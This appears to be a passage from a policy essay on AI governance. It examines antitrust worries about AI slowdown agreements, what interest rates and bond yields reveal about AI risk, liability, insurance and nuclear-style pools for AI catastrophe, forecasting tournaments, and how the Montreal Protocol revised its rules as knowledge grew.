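Antitrust specialists discussed whether the companies needed a waiver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and one position it offered them was that existing antitrust principles make an exemption unnecessary. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for a waiver a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks. An American waiver would not protect companies from competition authorities elsewhere, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*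 that they had nobody in Europe to ask for one. Jurisdictional competition is a useful protection here because a private cartel has to get past many authorities, while a cartel written into a treaty would not.

The companies and the White House reached one arrangement, the voluntary accord of 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu summarized it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord would not work as a cartel because it doesn't restrict any company's output.

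### Capture in the other direction

So far the suspicion has been that companies want rules that are too strict for their rivals. Companies that capture a regulator often want weak rules, or weak enforcement. Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold studied both possibilities in *AI regulation* (2025). They model regulation within one country as a sequence of moves:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
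2. Companies decide whether to comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates it.
4. Companies may leave the market altogether, as Google and Meta left China.

When many countries play this game at once, companies can threaten each government with moving somewhere more lenient. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and prevented it from enforcing European law, and that the French AI company Mistral partly succeeded in shifting EU policy in its favour. These examples illustrate the model, which does not test how common capture is. But they pose a problem for the competition objection, because Ireland's wish to attract technology companies is a good example of jurisdictional competition.

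In the model, companies also have an innocent reason to support harmonization, because one set of rules costs less to follow than fifty. Lancieri and his co-authors expected large countries to set their own policies on chips and data and to cooperate only where the benefits were clear. They did not expect a worldwide regime soon. Their main concern was that companies would get all governments to settle on hardly any regulation. Rules would then be uniform without any treaty, so opponents of regulatory cartels should worry about this outcome too.

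### When less output is better

Economists condemn cartels for depriving people of goods worth more than they cost to make, but that reasoning fails if the goods harm others. James Buchanan, whose later work with Brennan treated governments as revenue-seeking monopolists, made this point in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). A monopolist already produces less than competing firms would, so a pollution tax that helps in a competitive industry can do harm in a monopolized one by cutting output too far.

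Suppose buyers who already have Q units of a product will pay at most 100 − Q dollars for one more, and each unit costs $20 to make. Competing firms sell 80 units at $20. A cartel maximizes its profit by selling 40 units at $60. The table shows the total gain to buyers and sellers minus the harm to bystanders.

| Harm to bystanders per unit | Net benefit under competition | Net benefit under a cartel |
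|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,200 | $2,400 |
| $10 | $2,400 | $2,000 |
| $20 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $30 | $800 | $1,200 |

At $30 the best output is 50 units, with a net benefit of $1,250, so the cartel happens to come close to the best result. If a government also taxed the cartel $30 a unit, it would sell only 25 units and the net benefit would fall to about $940.

Buyers still have a grievance. With harm of $30, they lose $2,400, while the cartel saves bystanders $1,200 and earns its members $1,600. The subscribers who sued the AI companies could be right that a slowdown would cost them something, but it could still be a good idea. A government could get the same reduction by selling 40 permits at up to $40 each, so that the public would receive the $1,600 instead of the companies.

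A cartel reliably reduces harm only if it restricts the harmful part of what its members do. Most of the danger that worries Amodei comes from new and more capable systems, while much of the companies' revenue comes from models already on sale. An agreement that raised the price of AI services such as translation but did not limit the largest training runs would harm customers as a cartel does, without reducing that danger.

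A company that expects to profit from a safety rule may still be right about the danger, as DuPont was when it supported limits on ozone-damaging gases while developing substitutes for them. The bootleggers in Yandle's example stood to profit from bans on Sunday liquor sales whether or not Sunday drinking was harmful, so their support was not evidence either way. A profit motive is a reason to read the rule closely and to look for evidence from people who would not profit from it.

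### Signs of a cartel

International agreements on air travel have both set common standards and fixed prices. A 1944 treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for pilots' licenses and aircraft maintenance, among other things, but does not set fares. From 1946 the airlines fixed most international fares through their trade association, with their governments' approval and an American antitrust exemption. Loftleiðir, an Icelandic airline outside the association, sold much cheaper tickets across the Atlantic, though it flew slower planes. The safety standards would have worked just as well without the fixed fares.

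Several features would help to show which kind of agreement an AI limit is:

| Question | Sign of a cartel | Sign of a safety agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Prices, sales or customers | The dangerous activity |
| Who gets quotas or permits? | Existing firms, free of charge | Anyone who meets the standard, or the highest bidder |
| Can newcomers qualify? | Only if existing firms or officials agree | Yes, by passing published tests |
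| Which outside products does it ban? | Cheap rivals, whatever their risk | Products that fail the same tests |
| What may companies discuss? | Prices and release dates | Accidents, tests and safeguards |
| Who checks compliance? | The members | Outsiders with no stake in the members' profits |

Share prices can also be used as evidence, as they were for the Basel accord. If investors expect a limit to work as a cartel, shares in the companies it covers should rise when the limit becomes more likely. But shares could also rise because investors expect the limit to prevent a disaster that would destroy the industry, so share prices alone cannot show whether it works as a cartel.

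By these signs, the two treaty drafts look mostly like safety agreements. MIRI has no AI models to sell, and Miotti's 2023 cap would have outlawed GPT-4 instead of protecting it from rivals. MIRI's cap applies to each training run, so there is no fixed total to divide among developers, and newcomers may train up to the same limit as everyone else. MIRI's exemption for existing models and its limit on chip production are more worrying, because both could protect established firms. A charge on the use of models above the cap could at least return some of the protected companies' extra profit to the public.

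The industry's proposals are harder to judge because they omit most of these details. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators is a good sign. It would be a bad sign if the leading companies negotiated a limit on progress among themselves, even if they all sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster, because they would be choosing how much competition each of them faced.

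## Do markets aggregate knowledge about catastrophic risks?

In Hayek's tin market, prices combined what thousands of people knew because anyone who ignored a shortage lost money. Prices can combine knowledge about a danger in the same way, but only under three conditions:

- A trader who foresees the loss can profit from it and will be able to collect.
- The loss falls on whoever causes it.
- Similar losses happen often enough to show whose judgment is good.

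Car insurance meets all three conditions fairly well. An insurer that underestimates how often young drivers crash loses money within a year and raises its prices, and careless drivers pay more. An AI disaster that killed everyone would meet none of the conditions, and even much smaller disasters would not meet the second or third.

Even a well-informed market may react to a danger too late. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell about 12% that day, far more than those of the other main contractors. A presidential commission reported in June that a seal in Thiokol's booster had failed. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites the case as an example of how well markets can work. But Thiokol's share price had given no warning before the launch, although its own engineers had argued against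 it the night before.

### Bets that cannot pay

Suppose a contract pays $100 if AI has killed everyone by 2030. No buyer would be alive to collect the payout, so the contract is worthless to her however likely she thinks the disaster is. Its price would be near zero whether the probability of disaster was 0.1% or 50%.

Bettors can get around this by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky never repays if he is right. If he could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, the bet was good for him only if he thought the risk was above about 35%. If other loans would also have charged him 5.5%, any risk at all made the bet worth taking. The terms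 a borrower will accept therefore depend on his credit as well as his beliefs. He also has to keep enough money to repay the loan, so he can't spend much of it beforehand.

Betting on economic growth is easier because the winners will be alive to collect. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes one such bet, which the economist Benjamin Moll arranged in August. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and another skeptic staked $240,000 against it. At those odds, the optimists need a 20% chance of winning to break even.

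### Interest rates as a warning

Nobody can trade extinction directly, so economists have looked for signs of it in prices that people pay for other reasons. The best known is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In a standard model,

r = time preference + yearly extinction risk + growth term

Time preference is how much people prefer having something now to having it later. The growth term accounts for people who expect to be richer later having less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. With 1% time preference, a growth term of 2% and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 5%. A lender who would want $103 back next year on a $100 loan if she were sure to be alive would want about $105 if there were a 2% chance of human extinction before then.

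Chow and colleagues used this logic to argue that investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon. The prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should raise real rates. Their simplest version of the formula gives a real rate of 31% if growth is 30% a year, a common definition of explosive growth. They fed published forecasts of AI progress into a fuller model, which predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never came. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and a year earlier Britain had sold a 50-year bond at minus 2.4%. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that investors had mispriced government bonds by about $1 trillion.

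Rates have risen since, but remain far below those levels. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought heavy borrowing to build data centers was probably part of the reason, and such borrowing would raise rates even if nobody feared AI.

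There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60 years. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how threats to all of humanity affect interest rates.

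Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected to this argument on the grounds that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accepted in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that growth might not raise rates if it consisted of new products that people wanted as much as the old ones, but extinction risk would still raise them.

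Interest rates have worse problems as a measure of danger. In the model, raising the chance that transformative AI is deadly from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Rates might therefore show that investors expect a huge change, but would hardly show whether they expect it to be good or bad. Disasters that leave survivors are even harder to detect, because people who fear them may save more, which lowers rates.

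Small risks would also be undetectable in interest rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 estimates, skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. Spread evenly over the years, these risks would add about 0.005 and 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate. Ordinary news can move bond yields by more than that in a day, so interest rates cannot help show which estimate is more accurate.

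### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how American government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. If investors took a release as news that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. On average they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

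Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this was luck by comparing the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the many kinds of bonds they tested, they found that in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the chance of such a large change without any real effect was 3.9%. In the 30-day window it was 13.2%, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

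They then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict events. After 17 releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner, and after 13 they expected it later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that suggested faster progress.

In the simplest model, each release lowered investors' expectation of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of each. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. Investors could have lowered their estimate by that much only if it had started at 2.93% a year or more, which is hundreds of times what the 0.38% forecast implies for extinction. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call their estimates surprisingly large, and they discuss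 other explanations:

- AI may make shareholders richer and the people who buy safe bonds poorer, so the second group saves more.
- The gains may go to rich households, which save much of their income.
- Faster growth would help the government repay its debts, which makes its bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favor this explanation.

The price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly move around the releases, which counts somewhat against the third explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) finds that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, which a good theory would also have to explain.

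Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same bond yields. The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded that investors had lowered their growth expectations, their fear of extinction, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The July 2026 version of the study concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Kung and his co-authors think investors have bet heavily on AI. Investors probably learned something from the releases, but if economists can't agree whether the news was good or bad, a regulator can't use bond yields to decide how strict a compute cap should be.

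### Tyler Cowen's challenge

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asked why people who fear AI do not invest accordingly. He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw some risk that it would kill everyone. Chivers therefore thought that betting against the market would probably lose money, and would be pointless if AI did kill everyone.

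Cowen answered that people worried about AI could buy put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, and is cheap if that price is far below today's, because it then pays only in a crash. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary investments. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe in which the owner could profit from them. He added in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that someone who paid for the puts out of savings and then died suddenly would not have consumed any less. He suspected that the worriers did not buy puts because, deep down, they did not expect AI to turn out so badly.

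The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). He wrote that people worried about AI safety had mostly advised him to buy, starting with shares in Nvidia, and that some recommended options that pay if the whole market rises quickly. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this carries some chance of extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias admitted it was "a little embarrassing" that their investments looked so much like those of AI optimists.

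A hypothetical example partly supports Yglesias. Suppose someone worried about AI puts the yearly chance of extinction at 0.5%, with a 20% chance that a market crash would come first. She considers buying $10,000 of put options that would pay $300,000 in a crash. Her fear of AI raises her estimate of the chance of that payment by 0.1 percentage points, which adds $300 to the options' expected value, or 3% of their price. Buyers of such options have usually lost more than that on average, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. She could therefore reasonably decline to buy them even if she sincerely fears extinction.

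Cowen's challenge is harder to answer for people who expect a survivable disaster soon. Amodei feared a takeover of much of the internet, which would probably hurt share prices while leaving investors alive to collect. Anyone who gave such a crash a 10% chance within the year should value the same puts at $30,000 or more, provided the exchanges kept working. Even so, refusing to buy them shows only how strongly an investor holds her view, which is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

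High prices for AI shares do not show that investors feel safe either, because fear of AI could raise those prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI software wrote under Chen's direction, describes investors who buy AI shares as protection against an AI boom that takes away their livelihoods. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026) looks at what companies spend. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending is strong evidence that their managers expect growth, but it reveals little about danger, partly because a company does not pay for all the harm it causes.

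### A company that cannot pay

A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Lawyers call someone too poor to pay damages "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans to release an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. Since the company can lose no more than it is worth, its expected loss is $100 million, and it will go ahead if it expects to earn more than that. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the public $5 billion on average but save the company only $50 million, so the company would not spend $60 million on it.

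The example assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If proper care includes the safety measure, adopting it saves the company the whole $100 million, so it would spend the $60 million. It would still refuse to spend $200 million on a measure worth $5 billion.

This also gives shareholders little reason to pay for research on the danger. If the risk is 1% rather than 0.1%, the public's expected loss is $9 billion higher, but the shareholders' is only $90 million higher. Even a share price that combined everything investors knew would leave out 99% of the possible damage.

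The leading AI companies are worth much more than $10 billion, but most of that value is expected future profit, which would shrink or disappear after a disaster, just when victims were suing. A commenter on Overcoming Bias wrote that lawsuits are no remedy for extinction, and even a company worth $1 trillion could not compensate people for it.

### Compulsory insurance

The usual remedy is to make companies insure themselves for the full damage they could cause. In the example, a fair premium would be $10 billion, or $5 billion with the safety measure, so the company would have good reason to adopt it. The insurer would also have a reason to study the danger and inspect the company. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, was able to make boilers safer this way because they exploded often enough for its engineers to learn why.

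Insurers lack both the money and the data to cover an AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though the figure may be lower. That would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital in total in 2025, and they also need it for earthquakes and hurricanes.

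Some insurers are withdrawing even from ordinary AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business cover. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could survive a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake in one widely used model that caused thousands of losses at once.

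Insurers can exclude a risk because they can't estimate it, so these exclusions don't mean that they expect a catastrophe. American insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 2001 for this reason, and resumed when the government agreed to share the largest losses. A law requiring full cover for AI might therefore work as a ban, since nobody would sell the policy. A smaller requirement would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uninsured, but insurers would start collecting data on smaller accidents.

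### Nuclear liability pools

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, and the United States dealt with it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Owners of large reactors must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American power reactors share the bill, up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and shared payments together cover about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about the rest.

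When nuclear plant owners share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to watch the others. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A similar cost-sharing pool for AI companies might make Google care how carefully OpenAI tests its models. It would also give competitors another reason to talk privately, so antitrust rules would have to cover it.

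However, $16 billion is less than 2% of $1 trillion, and because the Act limits what companies owe, they are judgment-proof by law for anything larger. Japan instead imposed unlimited liability and required cover of ¥120 billion per site. Compensation for the 2011 accident at Fukushima has cost more than ¥10 trillion, over 80 times the required cover, and the government had to rescue the operator so that victims could be paid.

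### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argued that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster it risked. Companies would then have to take account of catastrophes for which nobody could make them pay afterward.

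Suppose a system has a chance p of causing a near miss and a chance q of causing a catastrophe with loss L. For the company to face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive damages D must satisfy

p × D = q × L

The table assumes a loss of $1 trillion, a 5% chance of a near miss and a company worth $10 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Damages for a near miss | Can the company pay? |
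|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $20 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | No |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | No |

The method works best for smaller risks. For larger ones the company becomes judgment-proof again, though compulsory insurance, which Weil also recommends, could somewhat raise the limit on the damages it can pay.

A court would also have to know how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a near miss in this sense, but a jury would have struggled to say whether the chance of something far worse had been one in a thousand or one in a million, and the damages would differ a thousandfold. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. The harm in July was small, so even ten times the compensation would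 be small. Legislatures could perhaps write special rules for AI, but companies would then have even more to gain by hiding their near misses. If a disaster happened without any near misses first, no damages would have been awarded before it.

### Forecasting without results

Forecasting tournaments try to pool knowledge without bets on the outcome. They normally score each forecast against what happened, often by squaring the difference between the two. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that didn't happen gets a penalty of 0.01, and one who gave it 0% gets none. People can only score a forecast of extinction if extinction doesn't happen, so a forecaster who wants the best score should say 0%, whatever he believes.

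The Forecasting Research Institute tried to solve this in its 2022 tournament of 169 participants by rewarding them, on some questions, for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This gave them a reason to think carefully, provided they expected the others to do the same, but they could all have shared the same mistake. Months of discussion did not bring the forecasters and the specialists much closer together. In a later project, the institute had people with opposing views on AI risk work together for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics.

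The tournament's short-term forecasts could be checked. In 2022 the skilled forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which is a reason to doubt that either group understood how fast it was progressing. But participants who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction, so short-term accuracy is no guide to whose extinction forecasts to believe.

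Surveys give higher figures. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 AI researchers in a 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The question also covered permanent loss of human control, and respondents were not rewarded for accuracy. Still, the difference in wording does not easily explain a gap as wide as that between 0.38% and 10%.

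More years of experience would reduce uncertainty about the yearly risk of a catastrophe very slowly. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should think there is a 52% chance that the lower figure is right. It would take about 330 such years for her to become 95% sure.

### Would a central body do better?

A regulator would have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from either, and it could not tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk any sooner than an insurer could. But the knowledge objection is usually that officials do worse than people who know more and decide for themselves, and that comparison is much less favorable to private decisions when the risk is catastrophic.

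In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that liability works better when companies know more than officials about the danger and the cost of avoiding it, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. Both reasons for regulation apply strongly to an AI catastrophe. Developers do know more than officials about their own systems, but they have never seen a catastrophe either, and a reporting duty could give officials much of that knowledge. A body that collected reports of near misses from every company would have more evidence than any one company or its insurer.

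Officials also have poor incentives. They get the blame for a visible disaster but very little for discoveries that a ban prevented, so they may be too cautious. During a race with a rival country, they may be too lax, and they have no price signal they can use to work out which mistake they are making.

If market prices leave out 99% of a possible loss, though, we know they understate the risk, and a public body can at least try to count all of it. This favors regulation for disasters too large for any company to pay for. For ordinary harms, such as errors in medical advice, courts and insurers get new evidence every year, and a regulator has much less to add. The argument doesn't by itself justify a world authority, because a national regulator has the same advantages over the market, except that it may give too little weight to victims abroad.

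## How have international technology agreements revised their rules as knowledge grew?

An authority that knows too little when it writes a rule can still regulate well if it corrects the rule as it learns. Critics of global regulation doubt that this happens. A country can change its law by an ordinary vote, but a treaty normally changes only when dozens of governments negotiate and ratify a new text, so the first drafters' mistakes could last for decades. Governments have faced this problem in regulating gases, poisons, nuclear material and ships, and in several cases they found ways to avoid the delay.

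### The ozone treaty

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that sunlight breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. When governments met in Montreal in September 1987, nobody knew how large the damage would be. British scientists had found a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, but researchers still disagreed about its cause.

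The governments agreed on modest targets. The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Treaty Series, 1990) required industrial countries to freeze their production and use of CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. A two-thirds majority could cancel the last cut if new assessments made it look unnecessary. For halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, the protocol required only a freeze from 1992. A negotiating draft kept by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, noted that governments still needed data on how much halon people used and how badly it harmed ozone.

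Two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists who had flown instruments through the Antarctic ozone hole announced results that pointed to chlorine from CFCs as the cause. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also thinned by 1.7–3% over the northern middle latitudes since 1969. Governments tightened the schedule for cutting CFCs in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table shows the amount of CFCs that an industrial country could produce or use, before exemptions, as a share of its 1986 level. It draws on the original text, the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992).

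| Year | Signed in 1987 | Revised in 1990 | Revised in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The London revision dropped the small cut due in 1993 and added much deeper cuts for later years. It also scheduled a review for 1992, and India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports that new evidence of faster ozone loss spurred the governments at that meeting. Governments also replaced the freeze on halons with a ban from 2000, then moved the ban forward to 1994.

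National governments had often acted first. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the treaty has always let members adopt stricter rules than it requires. According to Chemical Week's *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*, the 1992 deadlines brought the treaty into line with plans that the United States and Europe had announced earlier that year. Members therefore revised the global rules partly by drawing on the kind of variety in national policy that defenders of jurisdictional competition value.

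### Adjustments and amendments

The drafters gave the treaty two procedures for change, only one of which requires a new round of ratification. An adjustment alters the schedule for a gas already on the list. Governments try to reach consensus on it, but a two-thirds majority can decide if they fail. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice and binds every member, including any that voted against it. Controlling a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

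In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used both an adjustment and an amendment. The European Community had to approve the amendment formally but not the adjustment, according to CORDIS's *Montreal Protocol amendment increases CFC/halon controls*. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, about 17 months before the amendment did. The amendment extended the controls to more CFCs and two solvents, and it created a fund to help developing countries comply. According to UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), it also changed the voting rule. The original rule required the majority to represent at least half of the members' consumption, which favored the largest users. The new rule requires majorities among both developing and industrial countries, though in practice governments have always reached consensus.

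Amendments can be very slow. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not damage ozone, but scientists knew by about 1990 that they are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them to the Montreal Protocol in 2009. Governments agreed only in October 2016, in Kigali, and the United States did not ratify the change until 2022. The current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires most industrial countries to cut HFCs to 90% of a baseline from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 and 15% from 2036.

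The treaty's parties thus revised the limits on listed gases quickly but were slow to add new gases to the list. Under an AI agreement with the same two procedures, governments could lower a compute cap by adjustment. They would probably need an amendment to cover the compute used to run models, and by then they might have been misjudging the danger for years.

### Where the knowledge came from

Knowledge of how to do without CFCs was scattered, much as Hayek would have predicted. Refrigeration engineers, firefighters and the people who cleaned circuit boards each had some of it, but diplomats and atmospheric chemists did not.

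The treaty required governments to review its rules at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from expert panels. *Assessment Panels* reports that UNEP started four panels in 1988, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. It merged the last two in 1990. Many of the technology experts worked for companies that made or used the gases. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, the historian of the treaty, credits the technology panel with much of the treaty's success, because its experts solved technical problems together and took the answers back to their firms. AT&T, for example, announced in 1988 that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made partly from orange peel. In 1989 the panel concluded that industry could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, though diplomats had struggled to agree on a 50% cut two years earlier.

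Experts from industry also have interests to protect, and some may exaggerate how hard a change would be. Members of the technology panel therefore publish a declaration of their interests and, according to UNEP's *TEAP members*, promise to renew it every year. Because makers and users of the gases wanted different things, each could also correct the other. The panels only advise governments, which make the decisions.

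The limits applied to the total for each group of gases, which further reduced what governments had to know. To calculate the total, each country multiplies the tonnes of each gas by the damage that a tonne of it does to ozone, relative to a common CFC, and adds up the results. A country that uses 100 tonnes of CFC-12, with a weight of 1, and 100 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8, has a total of 180. It may cut either gas to meet its target. International officials did not have to decide whether a tonne of CFC was more valuable in refrigerators or in sofa cushions. Governments could leave the choice to companies by handing out tradable permits or by taxing the gases, as the United States did from 1990, initially at $1.37 a pound.

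### Substitutes and the companies that sold them

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980. New limits looked unlikely, and without them hardly anyone would have bought substitutes that cost several times as much as CFCs. In 1986 the company announced that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified them, and it supported an international limit. On 4 March 1988 its chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, but twenty days later, after the report on northern ozone loss, the company announced that it would stop.

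DuPont and a few other large chemical companies expected to profit from the switch to substitutes, because CFCs were cheap and easy to make while the substitutes required new plants and patents. The prospect of regulation prompted discoveries that companies had no commercial reason to look for, since the people harmed by ozone loss were not DuPont's customers. This contrasts with Kirzner's argument that regulation prevents discoveries that nobody will ever know were lost.

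Some of the first substitutes caused problems of their own. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still harmed ozone, though much less than CFCs, and governments put them under control in 1992 as well. HFCs replaced many HCFCs, and then governments had to limit HFCs too. Both families of gases were better than CFCs, even for the climate, so this was a costly correction and not a failure. But it supports the critics' claim that regulators cannot fully foresee how an industry will respond to a rule.

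### Exemptions

For some uses, the banned gases had no good replacement when the deadlines came. According to a UNEP working paper, before the Copenhagen meeting Norway wanted a ban by 1995 with no exceptions, while the European Community wanted to allow temporary "essential uses". The governments chose to allow exemptions, but a use qualifies only if it matters for health, safety or the functioning of society and has no feasible alternative.

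Asthma inhalers were the largest case. The most common kind of CFC inhaler left the American market at the end of 2008, and the typical payment by privately insured patients rose from about $14 to $25 because the replacements were under patent. Some other CFC inhalers stayed on sale until 2013. The agreement's current text has narrower exemptions for HCFCs until 2030, including solvents for making rocket engines and a spray for treating burns.

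Lobbies also used exemptions to delay change. Industrial countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, which farmers pump into soil to kill pests, in 2005. That year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 level, largely for strawberries and tomatoes. For each exemption, officials must judge how much a particular use is worth, and Hayek thought they lack the knowledge to do this. They managed fairly well with CFCs because there were few requests and the number kept falling. A compute cap might bring requests from most branches of science and industry, and the number would probably rise.

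### Poisons, reactors and ships

LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 35 international bodies that people commonly cite as models for AI agreements. Three of them show other ways to revise a rule.

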